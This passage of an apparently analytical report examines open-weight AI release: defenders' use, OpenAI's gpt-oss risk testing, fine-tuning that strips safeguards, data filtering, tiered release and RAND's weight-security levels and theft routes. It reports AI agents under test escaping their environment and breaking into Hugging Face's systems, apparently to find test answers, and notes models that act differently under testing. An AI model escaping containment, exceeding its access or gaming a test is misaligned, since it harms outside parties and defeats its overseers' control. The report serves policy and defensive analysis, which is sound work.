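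Inspection is unreliable even for software. In 2024 an attacker planted a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool in many Linux systems, after spending years gaining the trust of its volunteer maintainers. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found it because remote logins were taking about half a second too long. Because the code was open, he could trace the delay to its source and warn everyone. But he wasn't looking for a backdoor, and the attacker had hidden the harmful part in binary test files, which people don't normally read. A model's weight file consists entirely of binary data that people can't check by reading.

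Inspectors also have to choose which models to examine. According to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), Hugging Face hosts more than 200,000 text-generation models. The best-known ones attract plenty of researchers, but a modified copy with a few hundred downloads may never be examined closely.

Open models differ most from software once someone has found a fault. Suppose 1,000 companies run an open model, and researchers discover that a certain text makes it leak its user's data. The developer publishes a repaired version, which the companies want because they are at risk. If 800 install it, the flaw affects 80% fewer of them. Suppose instead the researchers discover that the model gives useful instructions for attacking power stations. Even if the developer publishes a version without that ability and all 1,000 companies install it, anyone who wants the instructions will keep the old file. Inspection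 can therefore protect users from a faulty model much as it does in software, but it does far less to protect other people from the users. The signatories concede that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse".

### The same tools for defenders

Advocates of releasing weights argue that attackers will use advanced AI whatever happens, so defenders need models of comparable ability to detect attacks, simulate them and respond. Mark Zuckerberg made a similar argument in 2024, writing that if everyone has models of about the same generation, governments and large institutions can use their greater computing power to check bad actors who have less.

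The Center for AI Safety's newsletter issue *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* replies that equal tools generally favour the attacker. If someone used an open model to make and release a deadly pathogen, the same model might help to develop a vaccine, but many people would die before it was ready. This reply is persuasive for biology, where defence means producing and distributing something physical. It is less clearly right for computer security, where a defender can sometimes find and fix a vulnerability before anyone exploits it. Woodward and Rogoyski think who benefits more there depends on the defender. A well-staffed company may gain more from AI than its attackers do, while an underfunded hospital with old systems faces better-equipped attackers and lacks the staff to use the new tools.

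Open models also don't yet give defenders abilities as good as the best available. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Woodward and Rogoyski report that on a simulated company network that took 32 steps to overcome, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one attempt out of ten, and the strongest closed models completed it in six or seven. In a separate test on 41 recent flaws in a browser engine, it never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, which the best closed models managed on about 20.

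The testers had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, so customers get more restricted versions than the ones tested. A defender whose closed model refuses the work may be better off with a weaker open one. The result also counts against release, because Kimi K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks, and one complete success in ten is enough to worry a badly protected company.

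### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Defenders faced this problem in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack, running them on closed models with reduced safeguards. The agents escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face believes they were looking for the answers to the test.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the intruders reached several internal clusters, a limited set of internal datasets and some of the credentials its services use. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's later finding that the only customer content they accessed was five datasets apparently connected with the test. They also read operational records of some search queries. According to OpenAI's account, reported in eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents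 Breached Hugging Face*, the agents ran code on dozens of servers and gained full control of one. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered any public model or dataset, and it checked that its published software was clean. The integrity of these public files mattered more than the stolen data because so many people get their models from the site.

To work out what had happened, Hugging Face needed to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. It first tried leading closed models through their commercial interfaces, but the log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker. The company then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines. It says the AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and that the attackers' data, including the credentials in it, never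 left its systems. It later used open-weight models, mainly GLM-5.2, to decipher most of the code that the agents had encrypted.

These are two concrete examples of open weights helping defenders. They also show that a provider's safeguards can obstruct a legitimate defender in an emergency, when there is little time to argue with the provider. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advises security teams to account for this problem when planning their investigation tools. Hugging Face likewise recommends having a capable model tested and ready on one's own hardware, but adds that its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

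The refusals were a matter of policy, and a provider can change its policy without publishing any weights. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that the Trump administration had made limits on cybersecurity abilities a condition of releasing the American models. OpenAI vets companies in advance for access to its specialised hacking model, and a company that had passed this kind of vetting might have got the help it needed. But it would have had to apply before the attack, and the provider could still have said no. A company with a local copy of a model doesn't need to apply for access or depend on a provider's approval.

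Conclusions about attack and defence in general are harder to draw from this case. GLM-5.2 helped Hugging Face understand the intrusion, which is easier than preventing one. The attackers used closed models that the models' own developer was running, so the case provides no evidence of how much damage criminals do with published weights, which any fair assessment would have to include. Hugging Face is also unusually good at running open models. In the comments on its disclosure, one reader asked whether a company without a server full of top-end chips could do the same, and another replied that four small machines were enough to run GLM-5.2. Many organisations have neither those machines nor staff who know how to use them.

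Some of the best-known defensive work with AI didn't need published weights. In July 2025 Google's agent Big Sleep found a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, in time for its maintainers to fix it before attackers could use it. The following month, a two-year contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, ended with automated systems that could find and repair flaws in real open-source projects. SQLite's code is public too, so both examples are good evidence for open software, which defenders can inspect with AI, but they don't show that defenders need open models to do so.

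### Data at home and many suppliers

Zuckerberg and the 2026 signatories both stress that organisations can run open weights without sending their data to a supplier. The log in Hugging Face's investigation, for example, contained live credentials that the company would otherwise have had to share with another company. Governments have the same concern on a larger scale. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a domestic system for running open or licensed models in government and critical services would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. Training frontier models domestically would cost billions, and more each year.

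The signatories also argue that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. This was already a practical worry when they wrote, since Anthropic had withdrawn two models worldwide in June 2026 after an order from the US government. Woodward and Rogoyski describe open weights as a hedge that the government of the producing country cannot switch off. The drawback is that the buyer imports a model whose safeguards anyone can remove and whose origins may be doubtful.

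Spreading copies of a model protects against local failures better than against flaws the copies share. A thousand hospitals that run the same open model on their own machines won't all lose it when one data centre burns down. But hidden instructions that hijack one copy will probably work on all of them, and no central provider can fix them all at once. Open distribution also has central points of failure, such as Hugging Face. If the intruders had quietly altered a popular model there, it could have reached many organisations that thought they didn't depend on a single supplier. Signing model files, so that users can check who published them, would reduce this risk.

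Using several different models, open and closed, protects better against shared flaws than using many copies of one. Open weights make this cheaper but don't ensure that people do it.

### Theft, and who is shut out

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it no longer has to guard them against theft, and other people can plan on the assumption that their enemies have them too. This spares a company such as Meta less work than it might seem, because it still has to protect its unreleased models and most of the know-how behind its released ones.

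Zuckerberg wrote in 2024 that America's adversaries were good at espionage, that stealing a model which fits on a thumb drive was fairly easy, and that most technology companies did too little to prevent it. On that argument, keeping models closed would leave the best ones with a few large companies and hostile states, while start-ups and universities went without. The thumb drive comparison was about right for his own model, which takes up 810 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, would take up 5.6 terabytes at the same precision, but a thief with a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could still copy it in about 75 minutes if nobody noticed.

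Whether developers can stop a determined state from stealing model weights is disputed. But even if Zuckerberg is right that a hostile state will steal every closed model within weeks, a fraudster or a small extremist group has no intelligence service to do the same. Keeping weights closed therefore denies them to most criminals as well as to law-abiding users, unless the thief publishes them or somebody releases an equally capable model.

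The theft argument is strongest when the only concern is competition between states. If the rival will get the model either way, publishing it also gives it to allies and domestic companies. The argument is much weaker when the concern is weapons that a few people could build with expert help, because publication gives the model to many dangerous people who could never have stolen it.

Supporters can also point to the failure of American export controls on strong encryption in the 1990s. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, academic papers and open-source software spread the knowledge anyway, and the government had dismantled most of the restrictions by 2000. This is a good precedent for weights that are already public, which no government can recall, but a poor one for weights that have never left the developer. Researchers could work out encryption methods themselves and publish them, while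 reproducing a frontier model takes a huge training run or a copy of the file.

Zuckerberg no longer argues for releasing everything. *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that he gave the risks of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, as the reason. He still makes the argument about power, and in a 2026 Wall Street Journal article, which the Center for AI Safety quotes, he called it dangerous to think that extreme concentration of power is the only safe path. Holding a model back would achieve nothing if rivals were going to steal it anyway and nobody else mattered, so his caution makes sense only if some models could do serious harm in the hands of people who would never manage to steal them.

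## The case for deciding each release by testing it

If some models are safe to publish and others are not, someone has to tell them apart before the weights are released. Supporters of a third view want developers to do this by testing each model. They ask what people could do with the model with its safeguards removed, how much of that they can already do without it, and whether the difference is acceptable.

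The US government took an early step in this direction in 2024. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights, but recommended building the capacity to monitor models and to act as they became more capable (Toh and Jain, 2026, *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*). The finding was about the models of 2024 and is of little use in judging today's, but the recommendation still applies.

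### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), experts broadly agree that openness should be judged by marginal risk. The report defines this as how far a release would raise or lower a given risk compared with existing alternatives, such as closed models or other technologies. The assessment therefore depends heavily on which alternative one picks.

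Suppose 1,000 people attempt the same harmful project, and 60 would succeed with the help of a new open model (these numbers are invented).

| What they could use instead | Successes without the new model | Successes the new model adds |
|---|---|---|
| A search engine | 20 | 40 |
| Last year's best open model | 40 | 20 |
| A rival's open model, released last month | 55 | 5 |

A developer who wants to publish will prefer the bottom row, and a critic the top one. The bottom row is correct for this decision because the rival's model stays available whatever the developer does, so withholding the new model would prevent only five successes. The top row instead measures how much open models as a whole have added to the danger.

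But the rival could have used the same argument a month earlier. If eight more releases each add five successes, 100 people will succeed, five times as many as with a search engine, and each developer could truthfully say that its own model added little. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) warn about this in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI's study of its own open model, and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well. In the example, a ceiling of 80 successes would stop the first model that exceeded it, even though that model added only five. But a ceiling works only while every developer respects it, because once one has published a model above it, the next can again argue that its own release changes little.

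*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Concordia AI and Z.AI, 2026) recommends that developers periodically check whether many small increases have added up to a large one. Concordia AI works on AI safety and governance, and Z.AI is the Chinese company behind the GLM open-weight models, so the advice comes partly from an open-weight developer. They also observe that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with existing tools.

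Zhang (2026) notes in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that marginal-risk comparisons can mislead unless everyone uses the same baseline, which is often hard to establish. Closed models are especially awkward as a baseline because how much a closed model raises it depends on how easily people get past the provider's filters, and that can change within days.

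### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI's study, by Wallace and colleagues, is the most detailed public example of such a test. Before publishing two models in August 2025, the company tested the larger one, gpt-oss-120b. Developers of earlier open models had tended to report how often the released version refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues instead modified the model before testing it, because an attacker would modify it before using it.

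The hypothetical attacker was a technically skilled group with good training software, the ability to collect data on a harmful subject, and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. This group could modify gpt-oss but could not have trained an equally good model from scratch.

Next they used reinforcement learning to remove the refusals, rewarding the model for answers that complied with unsafe requests. The refusal rate fell to near zero, and with a little adjustment the model kept its scores on general tests.

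They then trained one version for biology and another for hacking. The biology version practised using a web browser and worked through expert questions, including laboratory procedures with deliberate mistakes to find. The hacking version practised on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into a program to find a hidden piece of text. They trained both with OpenAI's own system, which few attackers could match.

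The main comparison was with o3, a leading closed OpenAI model of the time. For biology, the team used a version of o3 without refusals, to approximate what an attacker might get through jailbreaks. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the level at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The biology tests also covered the open models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. The table combines the study's results with the human scores in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

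| Test | Modified gpt-oss against o3 | Against other open models | Against human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical biology knowledge that is rarely written down | One point better | Level with Kimi K2 | Below the experts' consensus score of 80% |
| Long questions on the stages of making a biological threat | Worse | No clear difference | Above the experts' 20% |
| Finding faults in published laboratory procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek | Below the median expert's 42% |
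| Finding faults in unpublished procedures | Worse | Better than all three | Below the 36.4% of a strong expert |
| Professional hacking challenges | About three points worse | Not compared | No human score |
| Attacks on simulated networks, without hints | Both scored 0% | Not compared | No human score |

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more biology tests. On average, the modified model scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek's model with a browser.

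Training for harm made more difference in biology than in hacking. Much of the gain in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser, but gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tests, and browsing rarely helped with them. It failed for more general reasons, such as managing its time badly or abandoning a promising approach too soon. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve three quarters of the professional set. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching public code for flaws, but hundreds of failed attempts on a live system would probably attract attention.

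OpenAI published the weights after its internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the modified model did not reach the High level in biology or hacking. The company had also concluded that the release probably would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology, because on most tests another open model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level.

The baseline for comparison changed while OpenAI was working on gpt-oss. At first, OpenAI compared it mainly with DeepSeek's model, which gpt-oss generally beat. Then rivals released Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and OpenAI reported that these were advanced enough that gpt-oss didn't add much. gpt-oss had not become any safer in the meantime, and it could have looked like a larger step forward if OpenAI had finished sooner.

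OpenAI gave only its own model the harmful training, so the study probably overstated gpt-oss's lead over the other open models. That makes the claim of a small marginal risk more believable, but it also means OpenAI didn't measure how dangerous the other models, which were its baseline, could become with the same training.

Other limits may have made the modified model look weaker than it is. The training data were fairly small, the software around the model was simple, and nobody put back the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out before the original training. Most of the tests were harmless stand-ins for dangerous work. Some results were uncertain by several percentage points, so the one-point lead over o3 means little. In the model card's results for the final release, o3 scored higher on that test too.

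Outside experts reviewed the method and made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers marked as urgent. One of the other three urgent recommendations was to use stronger supporting software in all the tests. OpenAI decided against this because it expected little gain from rerunning them all.

The study is good evidence that gpt-oss added little danger in August 2025, but weaker evidence that open models as a group were safe to publish. Nobody has seen whether OpenAI would hold back a model solely because of such a test, since the company was selling access to o3 and already had a commercial reason not to give away anything better.

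### Removing safeguards from published weights

Wallace and colleagues assumed that attackers would remove the refusals, and earlier work had shown that this could take very little money or data. Among the attacks that Toh and Jain collect, Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of a version of Llama 2 with 70 billion weights for under $200 in computing. Yang and colleagues needed roughly 100 examples to undo a model's safety training. Qi and colleagues found that even harmless examples can weaken a model's refusals, so a company that fine-tunes a model for its own business may weaken them by accident.

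Those models are old, and researchers have since tried to make safeguards harder to remove. In August 2025 the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* judged that people could still undo the current methods in minutes with just dozens of training examples. One approach is unlearning, which means training a finished model to forget a subject. Concordia AI and Z.AI report that researchers have broken leading unlearning methods by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples.

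*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes Jain and colleagues' explanation that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying abilities. It usually adds a thin "wrapper" on top, so an ability that seems to be gone is still there, and a little more fine-tuning brings it back. On this account, refusals are easy to remove because the training that produced them left the dangerous knowledge in place.

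An attacker can remove an open model's refusals and also train it further in a chosen subject. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards, and that modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

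The attacker can also share the modified model. Concordia AI and Z.AI divide potential users into four groups, from ordinary people who change nothing to organisations with resources like a developer's. If a skilled team strips the safeguards and uploads the result, ordinary users only have to download it. Tamper resistance therefore has to hold against the most capable person who is willing to share the modified model. A safeguard that costs $100,000 to remove might deter nearly everyone, but once one person pays and publishes the result, others can use it without paying.

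Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards in any model. Developers can at best make removing them burdensome. This might still be very valuable if removal cost nearly as much as training a model from scratch, because an attacker would then save very little by starting from the published model.

### Filtering the training data

A safeguard might last longer if the model had never learned the dangerous material. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues trained several language models of the same design from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. One learned from unfiltered data, and the others learned from data with most of the text related to biological threats removed.

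The filter had two stages. A simple word search first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious biology words, which came to 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage. A small language model then checked the flagged documents and removed those it classified as too close to the dangerous material. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the second stage and removed every flagged document, including a lot of harmless biology.

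The researchers measured the effect with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that is harmless in itself but close to what someone making a biological weapon would need. The filtered models did poorly on it, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. They then fine-tuned the filtered models on text about biological threats, as an attacker might. The models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. Earlier safeguards had typically failed within several hundred steps.

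This is a large improvement, but 300 million tokens is only about one for every 1,800 tokens in the original training run. The group OpenAI imagined, with its seven-figure budget, could train on far more if it found enough suitable text. The models were also small and not especially good. The researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model could answer half of the four-option questions correctly, where guessing would get a quarter right.

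A filtered model can also use dangerous information it never learned if a user pastes in a document or the model finds one through a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking, a kind of further training that scrambles how a model processes harmful material, gave some protection against this. But no defence they tried withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied documents. This is a serious weakness because capable models increasingly have web access, and much of what a filter removes is on the web.

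OpenAI had less success with gpt-oss. It filtered out some hazardous material and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. To see whether the cut mattered, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that had not had the same cut. They trained both models to stop refusing, and the two then did about equally well in biology. Casper and colleagues count this as a case of ineffective filtering. The result doesn't really contradict O'Brien and colleagues, since a model can still learn a subject from half the data about it.

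Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to strengthen data filtering by also suppressing the unwanted subject during training. Normally each training step makes the model slightly better at predicting a piece of text. They mixed in steps that made it slightly worse at predicting text on the unwanted subject. They tested this with medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. To bring a one-billion-weight model's medical knowledge up to that of an unfiltered model, an attacker needed more than 20 times as many tokens of medical text as after filtering alone. With stronger suppression, models performed somewhat worse on text they were supposed to keep learning, though the trade-off improved as models grew.

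It is uncertain whether these gains carry over to frontier models, which are far larger. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that Rathi and Radford, working with models of up to 1.8 billion weights, found that filtering reduced performance on the unwanted subject more in larger models, which is encouraging. The same paper examines filtering in models trained on proteins instead of text. Developers of these models already leave out data on some viruses but had not tested how well this resists fine-tuning. A larger model may also learn more from the few dangerous documents a filter misses, and Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models will need more extensive filtering.

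Filtering also works better against some dangers than others. Casper and colleagues read the evidence as showing that it works best when a developer removes an entire field of science or engineering. It does not reliably produce a model that refuses harmful requests or avoids abusive language. Hacking is a particularly hard case because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. A developer could filter out most of virology and still sell a good coding assistant, but it could hardly filter out material on how software fails.

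Even so, the UK AI Security Institute listed filtering training data as one of its two most important techniques for open models, along with an audit by testers who have full access to the weights. Some of the institute's staff worked on the *Deep Ignorance* study, so its view is not an independent verdict on that work. But no safeguard that developers add after training has lasted nearly as long as filtering.

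### Proposals for tiered and staged release

If tests can separate safer models from riskier ones, developers need rules for acting on the results. Three proposals differ mainly on who makes the release decision and on whether the weights of the most capable models can ever be public.

| Proposal | Who decides | Basis for the decision | Weights of the most capable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Beyond the Binary* | Developers, with help from evaluators, standards bodies and governments | Demonstrated safety | Public if there is credible evidence that the risks are manageable |
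| Toh and Jain | Independent or public bodies | Capability, autonomy, field of use, purpose and safety record | Never public |
| Concordia AI and Z.AI | The developer | Expected harm, and society's ability to absorb it | Public, restricted or held back, depending on the risk |

*Beyond the Binary*, whose text dates from July 2025, argues that the burden of proof should generally be on developers to show that a model is safe before they release it openly. It also argues that, without a common standard, one company may freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous.

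Toh and Jain propose three tiers of access. Systems for learning would be deliberately limited and open to everyone, including anonymous users. Systems for research and business would require registration and monitoring, with stricter requirements for more capable systems. Frontier systems would be available only to vetted organisations through controlled channels. Regulators would rate each system on several scales and use the strictest rating to set its tier, so a fairly weak model that acts for long periods without supervision could be placed in the top tier.

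This scheme uses tests to assign each model a tier, and it would keep the weights of every frontier model closed, even if releasing them would add little risk. That would make sense if all the important countries joined. If some did not, a regulator could end up forbidding the release of a model when anyone could download an equivalent one from abroad.

The November 2026 framework by Concordia AI and Z.AI sorts models into three zones. In the green zone, the risk remains broadly acceptable even after someone removes the safeguards, and the developer can publish the model. In the yellow zone, the developer restricts access or releases the model in stages. In the red zone, the model has crossed a line, such as giving serious help with biological weapons, and the developer suspends the release.

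The framework sets a lower threshold for calling an ability dangerous if the developer plans to publish the model's weights. Models more capable than the best closed ones would get the most intensive checks and an outside audit, while those well below that level would get only simple checks. But the framework leaves the final decision to "holistic judgment" and gives no formula, so two honest developers could put the same model in different zones.

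Z.AI cites its own GLM-5.3, from August 2026, as an example of staged release. The company says vetted security partners tested the model first, broader access through an interface followed, and it published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Staging lets a developer change its mind while it still controls access. The developer may see how people misuse the hosted model, or give defenders time to fix flaws the model can find. Staging is less useful against a patient attacker, who can wait for the weights and do nothing suspicious before then.

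Under any release rule, the result of a test depends on the attacker it assumes. Zhang proposes that developers describe this attacker before testing, as medical researchers register a trial plan before they see the results. The description would cover the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. OpenAI did roughly this for gpt-oss. A standard form would make it harder to choose a weak attacker after seeing an awkward result, and easier to compare different companies' tests.

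### Objections from both sides

People who favour closed weights object that test results can go out of date while the published weights remain available. A test measures what attackers can do with the tools, data and training methods of the day, and all of these improve. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b in 2025 with simple supporting software, and in 2026 Casper and colleagues put the model's downloads at more than three million a month. If a new test showed that it had become more dangerous than anyone expected, OpenAI could not withdraw the copies already downloaded.

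A developer can allow for tools that improve after release by leaving a wide margin when it sets the limit, so that a model has to be well below the danger level on the day of release. An old model's marginal risk also tends to fall even as its absolute risk rises, because by the time better tools have made gpt-oss more dangerous, attackers will probably have better open models to choose from. This offers less reassurance, since it relies on other developers having published something more dangerous.

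Even a current test may miss something. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". If testers fail to make a model do harm, they might just not have found the right method. Concordia AI and Z.AI add that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a model may behave differently in the two. Training a model for harm, as OpenAI did, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Taken strictly, Krueger's point would rule out every release of a capable model, even through a closed service. It applies more strongly to open weights because their developer cannot correct a mistake after release.

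One objection is that requiring tests before release favours established companies. Concordia AI and Z.AI themselves list competition and lower barriers to entry among the benefits of open weights, and expensive tests would raise those barriers again. OpenAI reported that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, which would cost $4.2 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The attacker in its safety study also had a seven-figure budget, so a start-up that matched that budget might pay nearly as much for testing as for training. It would also need specialists in biology and hacking, whom a large company may already employ. Established companies will also find it easier to pass vetting if regulators decide who gets access, as Toh and Jain propose.

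Proportionate rules would address this for most models. *Beyond the Binary* found that some of the ten most downloaded open text models were about 400 times larger than others, and developers don't need to test the smallest ones by training them for biological attacks before release. Public institutes could also test the more capable models at their own expense, as the British and American ones did with Kimi K3. But a small company trying to catch up with the leaders would still face the full set of checks just as it became a serious competitor. Meanwhile, the leaders could sell an equally capable model through a closed service, under the looser limits the framework allows them.

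## Whether weights can be kept from a state

Withholding a dangerous model protects people less if a state can steal its weights, and Mark Zuckerberg expected that states could. Developers, critics and journalists now mostly judge defences against such theft by the two scales in RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, one for attackers and one for protection.

### Five classes of attacker

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff from frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. With their help, it defined five classes of operational capacity (OC). A class describes the resources behind a single operation, so one government can mount operations in several classes. The figures below are rough upper limits.

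| Class | People | Time | Budget | Other advantages | Typical examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited professional skill | Several days | $1,000 | None | Hobbyists |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Their own attack tools | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or one insider | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or the insider's access | Crime gangs, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
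| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Legal cover, interception of communications | Leading state-sponsored groups |
| OC5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | Access built up over decades | The top few priorities of the strongest states |

An insider has far less money and skill than a crime gang. RAND put them in the same class because defending against either takes about the same investment.

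The top cyber powers can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but they give only a handful of operations OC5 resources. Whether a developer can keep weights from a state therefore depends on how highly the state prioritizes stealing them. The developer might withstand a routine operation but not one of the state's few top-priority ones.

States also get more for their money than these budgets suggest. A new way of breaking into the Chrome browser might cost $500,000, but an agency that already has one can reuse it for very little. Meanwhile, the weights have become more valuable. Spending a billion dollars to steal GPT-4 in 2023 would have made no financial sense, since training it reportedly cost less than a tenth of that. The most powerful models now require billions of dollars in investment, according to the Greek news site Protothema, so even the largest operation on RAND's scale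 could cost less than developing such a model.

### Routes to the weights

RAND listed 38 attack vectors, meaning methods that could bring a thief closer to the weights, in nine categories:

- running unauthorised code, usually through a software flaw;
- obtaining somebody's login details, for example by trickery or by guessing passwords;
- breaking the system that checks those details;
- going around that system, for example by finding a forgotten copy of the weights on a less protected machine;
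- methods specific to AI, such as reconstructing a model from its answers;
- reaching data without normal access, for example by picking up the signals that computers give off;
- entering buildings by stealth or force, with a military takeover as the extreme case;
- tampering with equipment, software or services that the developer buys;
- bribing, blackmailing or planting people.

Attackers have already used the vast majority of these methods against real targets. Some are cheap, such as a $180 USB cable, mentioned by RAND, that gives its owner full remote control of a device. For a few methods, the researchers relied on experts who said they knew of cases that had never become public, or who thought a new method would probably work soon.

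The experts then scored how feasible each method was for each class of attacker, assuming an average technology company with only basic security. They judged eight methods likely infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. A company that prepares only for the attacks it sees from criminals could miss all eight. The scores for states are the least certain. The experts largely agreed about weaker attackers and ordinary hacking, but they disagreed about side channels (signals such as radio emissions or timing that reveal secrets) and how easily states can obtain large numbers of unknown software flaws.

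Strong defenses against one kind of attack don't make up for weak defenses against another. If a developer secures its weights well but a researcher leaves a second copy on an ordinary server, a thief can steal that copy instead.

### One theft, five levels of protection

Suppose a thief takes control of an employee's computer through a flaw in old software. He steals her password, uses it to reach a server that can read the weights, copies the file and sends it out over the internet. The breach at LastPass, a company that stores people's passwords, began this way, with a flaw in media software on an employee's home computer. The software's maker had fixed the flaw more than two years earlier, but the employee had not installed the update.

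SL1 should stop an amateur at this first step. It requires fairly frequent software updates, logins that need more than a password, access logs and the standard protections of modern cloud providers. If the employee's software is up to date, the known trick the amateur is using will fail, and he will probably try somebody else.

A professional with a few weeks may instead trick the employee into revealing her password. SL2 requires a developer to apply the industry's best practices everywhere. These include hardware security keys, small devices that staff need to log in, so the stolen password is useless on its own. The developer must also keep weights on servers and off laptops, encrypt them whenever they move, and bring in outsiders to test the defences. But SL2 doesn't cover insider threats, which RAND considered one of the biggest risks at this level.

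At SL3 the thief may be an employee with a valid password and key, so the developer has to protect the weights from people who are allowed to use them. Staff work through software that returns results without letting them copy the weights, and sensitive access needs approval from more than one person. SL3 also calls for planted decoys, routine searches for hidden devices, and two independent layers of security in case one fails. It focuses mainly on reducing the attack surface, meaning the parts of a system that an attacker could reach.

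Requiring a second person to approve requests helps most when few people have access. In the earlier calculation, with 50 people each 98% certain not to steal, the chance of at least one thief was 64%. The chance of at least two, who could approve each other's requests, is 26%. With 20 people, that chance falls to 6%, and the two would still have to find each other. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless no more than the low tens of people have access. Others thought that reduction unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified.

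An OC4 team can get past the SL3 interface if it knows of a software flaw that nobody else has found. At SL4, RAND no longer trusts software alone at critical points. The developer isolates the storage and uses hardware to limit how fast data can leave, so a thief who reaches the file can only take it out slowly. The developer must also have four independent layers of security, ban unauthorised devices, occasionally test employees' honesty and vet investors.

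An OC5 team might have tampered with the hardware before the developer bought it. At SL5, hardware and software come from the developer itself or an extremely reliable supplier, and nobody gets near the machines unsupervised. The weights, except those in production use, sit on a network with no outside connection, so even a thief who controls a computer on that network can't use it to send the weights out. RAND also asks for eight independent layers of security at this level, and protection for executives and staff who handle sensitive material.

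RAND found that SL5 was not achievable in 2024. It also thought that standard products and methods could not defend any internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. A developer that sells access to its model over the internet therefore has to invent part of its defence or accept protection below SL5.

### How quickly the file can leave

A model with a trillion weights at eight bits each takes up a terabyte. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer that in about 13 minutes, which leaves defenders very little time to react. If hardware limits all data leaving the protected area to 10 gigabytes a day, stealing the weights takes 100 days.

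| Model | File size | At 10 gigabits per second | At 10 gigabytes per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 billion weights, 4 bits each | 60 gigabytes | 48 seconds | 6 days |
| 1 trillion weights, 4 bits each | 500 gigabytes | 7 minutes | 50 days |
| 1 trillion weights, 8 bits each | 1 terabyte | 13 minutes | 100 days |
| 2.8 trillion weights, 8 bits each | 2.8 terabytes | 37 minutes | 280 days |

The second row shows why the size of the original file alone doesn't determine how long the theft takes. A thief who can run his own software inside could first store each weight less precisely, which halves the time but usually makes the model somewhat worse.

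A hundred days is also short for espionage. RAND notes that most advanced intrusions go undiscovered for years. But a thief who used the entire allowance would leave no room for legitimate work, and people would notice. If he hid his copying in 1% of the traffic, the terabyte would take about 27 years, and at 10% it would take just under three. The limit therefore works best with monitoring, although it still caps the speed of copying if the monitoring fails.

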